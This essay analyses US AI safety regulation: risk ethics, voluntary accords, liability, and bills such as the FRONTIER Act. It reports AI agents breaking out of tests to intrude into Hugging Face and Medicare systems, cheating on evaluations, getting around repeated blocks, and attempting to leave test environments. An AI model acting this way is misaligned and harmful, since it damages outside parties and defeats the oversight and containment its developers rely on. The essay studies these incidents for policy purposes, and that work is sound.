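The calculations used for SB 1047 weigh the harm a duty would prevent against its cost. They don't account for who bears the risk and who gains from it. OpenAI got the results of its tests, but Hugging Face's customers and Australian officials had not agreed to take part in them.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff (2012) review the philosophical debate about such cases in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*. One approach is that of T. M. Scanlon, who holds in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that others could not reasonably reject. Applying this test means comparing the strongest objection any individual has to a principle with the strongest objection anyone has to the alternative.

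A permissive principle would let developers test hacking agents with weak containment and say nothing if the agents escape. A person whose data is on Hugging Face can object that this principle exposes them to theft, gives them nothing in return and keeps them from protecting themselves. A developer can object to a stricter principle because containment costs money and disclosure is embarrassing. The developer's objection is weaker, so the person can reasonably reject the permissive principle. On this argument, people can claim safeguards and information even if the harm is improbable, without having to show that the total expected damage exceeds the total burden of providing them.

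Philosophers who accept this approach disagree about how much a low probability of harm matters. In his 1998 book, Scanlon did not discount a victim's objection by the probability of the harm, but he thought the probability affects how much care others must take. Those who take the *ex ante* view do discount the objection, because at the time of the decision each person faces only a chance of harm.

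Both views support duties that cost little to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a one-in-1,000 chance that a criminal would find the Medicare flaw before the agency did and cause $10 million in damage. Even when discounted by that probability, the agency's objection to OpenAI's silence was worth $10,000, far more than the cost of sending an email.

The two views can disagree about expensive safety duties. If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, each person's objection is tiny once discounted by that probability, though about ten of them will die. An *ex ante* theorist might allow the activity, while Scanlon's 1998 view gives more weight to the people who will die. The gap narrows for human extinction, because everyone shares a single outcome. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent, each person's chance of dying in it is also 2 percent, which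 is a serious objection on either view.

The usual objection is that every activity imposes some risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airliners occasionally crash into houses. If anyone who had not consented could forbid these activities, ordinary life would stop. Defenders of the argument answer that people are entitled to reasonable precautions but can't forbid the activity itself. A pedestrian can't stop others from driving but can insist that they have working brakes and stop after a collision.

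In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People who don't drive, for example, are exposed to the risks of traffic but benefit from ambulances and deliveries. A developer can make the same case, since Australians use AI models, Hugging Face's business depends on them, and OpenAI was testing for hacking ability partly to decide which safeguards its products needed. The affected people therefore gained something from AI testing, but they would have gained just as much from tests that stayed contained, and they gained nothing from the weeks of silence.

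Developers cannot get every affected person's consent when an agent might end up on almost anyone's server. A legislature therefore has to decide for the public which risks developers may impose, which is a good reason to require containment and prompt notice to victims. It is a weaker reason to require licensing, because licensing burdens developers enough that the size of the risk matters again. The argument also doesn't show that a risk exists, and someone who thinks an AI takeover is a fantasy will deny that developers are imposing that risk on anybody.

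### The intrusions as evidence of catastrophic risk

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The facts support that claim. Around 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, about 700 of them joined the attack, and OpenAI did not identify them as the attackers until a week after the attack ended. Models from four developers have entered outside systems, so carelessness at one company can't be the whole explanation.

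Skeptics have good answers to larger claims about the break-in. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it had told the agents to hack, though not to attack another company. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, not trying to gain power. LawAI notes that METR had already found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks." The break-in may therefore be better understood as cheating on a larger scale than as a first attempt at takeover. Hugging Face, which had no warning, detected the agents and shut them out.

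The Medicare case weakens one of these answers. That agent was assigned to research medical spending, which involves no hacking, and it still got around repeated blocks. But it too ran without the usual safeguards of a public model, and it did much less damage.

To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to do more than they did in either case. They would have to reach systems whose failure would kill people, and keep control long enough to do lasting harm while defenders tried to stop them. They could do this unintentionally, since an agent that ignores side effects while searching for answers could disable a hospital. The intrusions therefore raise the probability of a severe cyberattack more than that of human extinction, which would take many further steps.

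How much the 2026 intrusions should change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how surprising they would be if no catastrophe were coming. Suppose such intrusions are twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. A person who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent should raise it to about 2 percent, and a person who put it at 20 percent should raise it to about 33 percent. Both should worry more, but they would still disagree. A skeptic who already expected agents to cheat and escape occasionally without disaster following has little reason to change their estimate.

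Incident reports could narrow the disagreement if they included the number of runs as well as the number of failures. California alleges more than 80 losses of control, which would be alarming in a few thousand tests but very rare among the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it need not include the number of runs.

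## Whether voluntary promises or lawsuits would be enough

A legal duty is necessary only if no lighter measure would work as well. The Trump administration prefers to let companies promise safeguards and police themselves. Another option is to let developers decide how careful to be, and make them pay damages if they hurt someone.

### The June order and the September accord

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides this based on the model's hacking abilities.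 The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

The order sets no penalty for developers that don't participate, and it rules out using this part of it to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. The White House explained that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation," according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft allowed for a 90-day review, which industry representatives said would slow releases.

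The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Outsiders can't tell how large those gaps are. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials had finished the framework by early August but withheld it, although the order did not make it classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy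 is a serious defect in a voluntary scheme because the main penalty for breaking a promise is embarrassment, which depends on the public knowing the terms.

It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. A developer that saw Anthropic lose its two best products in June has a strong reason to accept an invitation from the same government. High participation would therefore be weak evidence that promises work without compulsion.

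The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, is at least public. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
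3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it sets no consequences for a breach (MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). A company that ignored it would face pressure from politicians, investors and customers, but the accord gives the government no new power to fine the company or block its model (Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies can "define what counts as safety." Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so a company could choose an undemanding auditor and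 still comply.

A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated false claims about privacy practices as deception, and it could treat a false claim about an audit the same way. But a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise if the company had promised only to aim for something. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. But they only "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that January date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

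The accord may already have had some effect. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and said the work supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can get source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. On paper, that is much more access than METR had after the Hugging Face break-in. The agreements also come more than a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin. But California sued OpenAI at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this the accord caused.

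### Why companies that want caution may still race

Competition gives a company a reason to break even a sincere promise. Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion in profit. Each can be cautious and test thoroughly before release, or it can race. If they move at the same pace, they earn $10 billion each. If only one races, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and after an accident both would lose customers and might face a ban. Each company that races therefore adds $4 billion to A's expected losses and $4 billion to B's. The table shows each company's profit minus its expected losses, in billions of dollars. The figures are invented.

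| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| **A races** | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If company B is cautious, company A gets 12 by racing and 10 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being cautious. A is better off racing either way, and so is B, so they both race and get 2 each when they could have had 10 each by both being cautious. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't change these payoffs, so each company still gains by breaking its word.

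A law can make caution the better choice for A, whatever B does, if the expected penalty for racing is above $2 billion. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty itself has to exceed $4 billion. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference in this example, so a weak law has much the same problem as a voluntary promise.

The case for voluntary promises is stronger if most of the danger comes from the first company to race. Suppose the first racer adds $7 billion to each company's expected losses and the second adds only $3 billion. A company that races alone earns $9 billion, less than the $10 billion it would earn if both were cautious. But a company that stays cautious while its rival races loses $3 billion, whereas it would break even by racing too. Each company therefore wants to be cautious as long as it is sure that the other is. They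 need a way to check on each other, which outside evaluators could provide without any fines.

Some companies behave as if this second version were more accurate. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed on September 12 to embedding outside evaluators in his company, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. But a company that secretly planned to race would make the same pledge, so the pledge proves little until the evaluators report. Agreements also get harder to keep as the number of companies grows, because one company that races can draw the others in.

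Private agreements also face a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts competitors from agreeing to slow down. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute requiring the same precautions of every developer would avoid most of this problem.

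Opponents of regulation can use the same table to argue against national laws. If the United States makes all its developers cautious while Chinese companies race, the whole American industry is in the position of the company that ends up with nothing. OpenAI suggested in March 2025 that China would take the lead if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws, and proposed a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government instead, as Fortune (2025) reported. This objection is stronger the more a duty slows a company down. Publishing a safety plan takes almost no time, but a company that has to wait six months for approval could lose its lead.

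An international agreement would help more, but so far governments have only exchanged promises. In November, Canada, Japan, Norway and other countries joined companies including OpenAI and Anthropic in a non-binding declaration, led by France, on sharing warnings of serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a University of Ottawa law professor, agreed with its contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow up (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

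Both versions of the example also include only the companies' own gains and losses. Even two developers that trusted each other completely would choose the amount of caution that suited them, which might be too little for Hugging Face's customers or a hospital's patients. This is a reason to make safety duties mandatory even if developers didn't compete.

### What companies did without compulsion

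Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This matches the prediction in the first table, even though Anthropic had been unusually willing to commit itself. The change broke no law, and SB 53 would not have prevented it, since developers may weaken their own frameworks.

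Developers do sometimes slow down voluntarily, as two did in summer 2026. After the agent intrusions, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No regulator ordered either company to do this.

But both pauses followed accidents, when carrying on would have brought more bad publicity and possibly lawsuits. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI's decision in late September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of self-restraint, because the company gave up a release over what its own testers found. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

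OpenAI does not think voluntary restraint is enough. On September 9 its chief lobbyist, Lehane, asked Congress to require testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity at the handful of companies that build the most capable systems (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments." Anthropic has drafted a federal bill of its own.

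Such calls are evidence that the competition problem is real, because companies know their own incentives better than outsiders do. A developer facing the incentives in the first table would want a law that binds its rivals as well as itself. But a developer would also want a law if it already met the requirements and its competitors did not, or if the alternative was a harsher law. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Lehane's list includes things OpenAI says it has begun to do, such as monitoring its agents, and critics suspect large companies of favoring rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

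OpenAI has also changed its position several times. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described how leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. That August, OpenAI (2025) told Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By May 2026, it was lobbying states to pass safety laws that the industry could accept, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). OpenAI's Lehane says the company came to support some bills it had not previously endorsed because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. That may be true, but the company's politics changed over the same period, and its requests alone can't justify a duty.

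One of Lehane's requests would have been inconvenient for OpenAI. He wanted a law requiring developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organization whose protected systems their models had materially accessed. He published his post the day before OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion, which the company had discovered four weeks earlier. OpenAI might have argued that the access was not "material," but the delay shows that a company can support a rule and still be slow to follow it when nothing forces it to.

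### Paying after the harm

In most US negligence cases, the victim must prove that the company owed them reasonable care, that it failed to take such care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A $20 million safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion accident prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so a company that expects to pay for its accidents will buy it without being ordered to.

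Liability is attractive when a risk is disputed because nobody has to settle the dispute in advance. A developer that thinks the danger isn't real can go ahead, and pays nothing if it is right. Developers also usually know more about their own models than legislators do. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), counted such knowledge as a main advantage of liability over regulation. He also identified liability's main weaknesses, which are that some injurers can't pay for the harm they do and others are never sued.

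A company's inability to pay matters most for the largest harms. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that helped to cause a comparable pandemic could lose only a sixteenth of that. If the chance of such a pandemic were one in 10,000 a year, society's expected loss would be $1.6 billion a year and the company's only $100 million. The company would have no financial reason to spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth over three times as much to the public. Liability works much better for smaller harms, such as a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage, because the company could easily pay for them.

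Causation is a problem even for smaller harms. Suppose a criminal uses a model, a textbook and two other chatbots to plan an attack. The victim has to show that the attack would probably not have happened without this developer's carelessness, and the developer can blame the criminal. If only a quarter of the victims with good claims can prove them, the company's expected payments fall by three quarters. An AI agent that breaks into a network by itself is a simpler case, since no criminal is involved. But the developer has the logs, and the victim may not know whom to sue, or may not even know that anything has happened, as was the case with Services Australia.

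Insurance could spread the cost, but insurers set prices from past losses, and catastrophic AI harm has no such record. One event could also produce claims from most of their customers at once. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. Reactor operators must now buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits operators' liability beyond that. The government also licenses and inspects reactors rather than relying on lawsuits to keep them safe. Liability would not work for human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

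### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a way to deal with developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when a developer causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. The company would then pay while it still exists and can afford to.

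Suppose a badly contained test has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 million per test. If one such test in 1,000 leads to a small accident, and each accident ends in a successful lawsuit, a court would need to award $1 billion per accident for the developer to bear the full expected cost. A developer facing awards that large would contain its tests much better.

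The court would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, so a jury would have to settle the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid. If the jury puts the probability at one in a billion, the proper award is $10 million instead of $1 billion. US constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual damages will rarely be lawful. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, but an award of $1 billion for an accident that cost $1 million would be a thousand times the damage. Heavy damages for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide those incidents, so the proposal needs a reporting duty to work.

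Defenders of liability can still argue that it adapts better than rules written in advance. A general standard such as reasonable care can cover carelessness that legislators did not foresee. The EU's computing threshold was out of date within a few years, and SB 53's definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. California's attorney general sued over the same break-in within four months, under laws not written with AI agents in mind.

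Courts' ability to adapt is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but they adapt only after something has gone wrong, and a final judgment can take years. That is too late to prevent a catastrophe that happens only once. A statute can also set a broad standard, as SB 1047 would have by requiring reasonable care before release. Duties imposed in advance also make lawsuits more effective, since test records and published safety plans help a judge decide whether a company was careless.

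### Which duties are still needed

The case for a legal requirement is strongest for reporting incidents and notifying the organizations affected. Voluntary promises and lawsuits both depend on this disclosure, because victims can't sue over an intrusion they don't know about and the public can't shame a company for a failure it has kept quiet. The Medicare delay shows that goodwill is not a reliable substitute for a requirement. Requiring developers to publish safety plans is justified for similar reasons and costs little.

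Mandatory testing and containment are easiest to defend for harms too large for a company to pay for, such as a biological attack that kills millions. Competition can weaken a company's promise to take precautions, as Anthropic's revision in February shows, and lawsuits can't make up for a weakened promise when the company couldn't pay the damages. For ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that loses its customers money, liability is probably enough.

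The case for requiring independent audits by law is less clear-cut because the companies have already promised them in the accord. If they hire their auditors on time and let them publish unwelcome findings, a law would mainly add common standards and make it harder for companies to back out. The case for a law becomes much stronger if the auditors only confirm what the companies have already claimed.

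Present evidence does not justify requiring approval before every release. Lighter duties combined with liability would cover much of the same danger. Requiring approval might still prevent a catastrophe that those measures would miss, but nobody has shown that officials could reliably recognize the model that would cause it. A power to suspend a particular model is justified only in a narrow form. Developers have sometimes stopped on their own, and a court can order a company to stop. Officials therefore need the power mainly when they have evidence that a model is dangerous and the company refuses to withdraw it, to cover the days before a judge can act.

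## The bills before the US Congress: permanent duties and emergency orders

When officials wanted Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, they had to use export law because Congress had never given them a power to act against dangerous AI models. Several proposals would create one. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. It relies on both grounds for compulsion, with permanent duties that apply whether or not anyone has found a threat and emergency orders that require an "imminent catastrophic risk."

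### Duties that need no threat

The permanent duties in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, resemble those in California's SB 53, but they increase with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger ones would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. The department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company would gain less than it does in California by promising little.

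The bill counts any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, whereas SB 53 counts it only if someone is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by July 23, three days after linking it to its agents. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a developer could argue that it never lost control of agents it could have switched off.

The very largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the department. At least every six months, this evaluator would report on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluator has to consider the probability and size of both, so it must take a position on the disputed risk. Given the same test results, an evaluator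 that shared the superforecasters' estimates might approve a model that one that shared the AI experts' estimates would reject.

An evaluator could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the flaw and recommended an adequate fix. This encourages caution, since the evaluator would face no similar penalty for being too strict. However, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, which encourages leniency. The developer would have to respond to each report within 14 days. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the department could make some corrections compulsory by regulation.

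ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report an incident, but not a company's failure to follow its framework.

### What counts as imminent

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's thresholds for catastrophic risk are the same as California's and New York's (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage). The risk must be "foreseeable and material," and the model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

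- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" but does not specify when the harm would occur. On a broad reading, a model already on sale that could foreseeably help someone build a weapon is a present risk, so the Secretary may act even if an attack is years away. A narrower reading would require the disaster itself to be close.

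The broad reading fits the wording better, and courts have read similar language that way. A federal law on hazardous waste allows lawsuits over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment." Appeals courts have allowed these suits when the danger already existed but any injury might come much later.

The narrow reading fits the rest of the bill better. An evaluator must alert the Secretary within 72 hours only if a model's inadequate protection poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, and that condition would exclude almost nothing if every existing risk counted as imminent. There is also precedent for relying on the ordinary meaning of a defined term, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* (2014) to narrow a broad statutory definition of "chemical weapon." Congress could avoid litigation over the question by stating how soon the harm must be expected.

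The emergency test also leaves out benefits, which the evaluator must consider. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model that the evaluator had approved because it was likely to save far more lives than it endangered. Officials may reasonably want to stop a disaster first and weigh benefits later, but the bill does not require them to weigh benefits even when they renew an order.

### Up to 45 days without a judge

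In urgent cases, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary decided there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to give written reasons with the order.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

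To keep the restriction, the Secretary would then have to issue a final order with a written finding. That order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on the facts at that time. The developer could challenge the evidence only after the final order was issued, before a federal district judge in Washington, DC, who could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims.

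Under these rules, the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 could have begun and ended without any judge considering whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic would still have been better off than in June, because the order would have had to describe the danger and any possible fix, and state what would end the suspension. The Secretary would also have had to send Congress a copy within three days.

Two gaps in the bill would allow weakly supported orders. Before issuing a final order, the department must apply any testing methods the Secretary has published that are relevant to the danger, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any. The bill also makes its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, however, Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked export law for a different reason, that foreign military intelligence might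 use the models, and a future Secretary could try to do the same.

### Federal rules and state laws

The bill before the U.S. House would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets, although "new" could mean only obligations that states adopt later. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, so California could continue to sue OpenAI for nuisance.

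As written, the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. For several months, companies could therefore have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

Preemption had already drawn criticism to the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade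 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Under a federal floor, states that worry more about AI can require more caution. However, developers usually release the same model nationwide, so the strictest state could set the rules for everyone. It may also be hard to tell whether the state or federal law is stricter. For example, a state might require audits twice a year but let the developer hire an unlicensed auditor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of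 who would decide whether such a law is "more protective."

### Four other proposals

Anthropic has shown legislators a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and meet the same thresholds for deaths and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

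US workplace law uses both approaches. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once, while officials who find one in an ordinary workplace must ask a court for an order if the employer won't cooperate. A judge can grant a temporary order within hours, so requiring a court order causes little delay when the evidence is clear. The requirement matters more when the evidence is technical and incomplete, because the judge may hesitate.

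The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems offered to customers and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which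 began in a test with an unreleased model.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's listed signs of superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

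| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | The model can be released |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model can be released |
| American AI Security Act | A planned release | The NSA | The model can be released after the deadline |
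| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | The Department of Homeland Security | The model stays in use |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Training above a computing threshold | Congress, then a new agency | The pause continues |

### One ambiguous model under five bills

Suppose one of the largest developers wants to release a new model in three weeks. The developer has asked 40 people without scientific training to plan a step in making a dangerous pathogen. Of the 20 who used the model, seven succeeded, compared with four of the 20 who had only a search engine. The model may have helped, but groups this small often differ by that much by chance. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but would take two months. In other tests, the model tried to leave its test environment in three of 1,000 runs and failed each time.

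Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could publish these results and release the model on schedule. Its evaluator might call the safeguards inadequate, and the department could demand another assessment, but neither step would stop the release. The Secretary could issue a provisional order under the broad reading of "imminent," but it would expire after 45 days, before the larger trial was finished. To extend the restriction, the Secretary would need to find in writing that the model was dangerous, and the trial was meant to determine whether it was.

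A judge applying Anthropic's draft would probably let the release go ahead, because seven successes against four are poor evidence of an imminent disaster. The NSA could still delay the release while it reviewed the results, but the developer would not have to wait for the larger trial if the deadline came before the trial finished. Homeland Security could do nothing under the AI Kill Switch Act before release, because the escape attempts happened in a test and no incident had occurred. If the model later caused a disaster, officials could order the company to use its off switch.

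Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the developer could not have trained the model. A reassuring result from the larger trial would not change that until the new agency was ready to review it. This is the only one of the five bills that would reliably stop this model, but it would also stop harmless models.

### Acting too late or too easily

If this model helps people make pathogens, someone might use it in March and release a pathogen in November. In March, no official could honestly say that an attack was imminent, but by November it would be too late to withhold the model. Under a narrow imminence test, officials would therefore miss the best opportunity to act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes a related complaint that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events.

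Federal mine safety law partly solves this problem by defining a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it. Under this definition, officials could often wait for more evidence about an AI model that runs only on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off within minutes. But they would have to act before the release of a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall it afterward. This definition would be better than "present or impending," but officials would still need good reason to expect harm, which the 40-person trial does not provide.

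A looser test would catch more dangerous models but also stop more safe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies release 40 frontier models a year and one is dangerous. A strict test that catches 30 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones would flag fewer than one model a year on average, but it would usually miss the dangerous one. A loose test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of safe ones would flag almost nine a year, about eight of them safe.

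If officials may suspend any of those nine models but don't have to suspend them all, they can choose the one made by a company they dislike. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic danger.

The law of war illustrates the risk of loosening an imminence test. In 1841, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster argued that a country may attack first only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means." In 2002, President George W. Bush's administration argued that the concept of imminence had to be adapted to enemies' capabilities. The next year the United States invaded Iraq, largely because of alleged weapons stockpiles that investigators never found. Claims about a capability are harder to check than claims about an attack in progress, and the people making them may have other motives.

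Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by giving officials less discretion. It could require every developer with results like the ambiguous model's to finish a larger trial before release. This rule would delay some safe models by two months, but officials could not apply it to only one company.

### What approval before release requires

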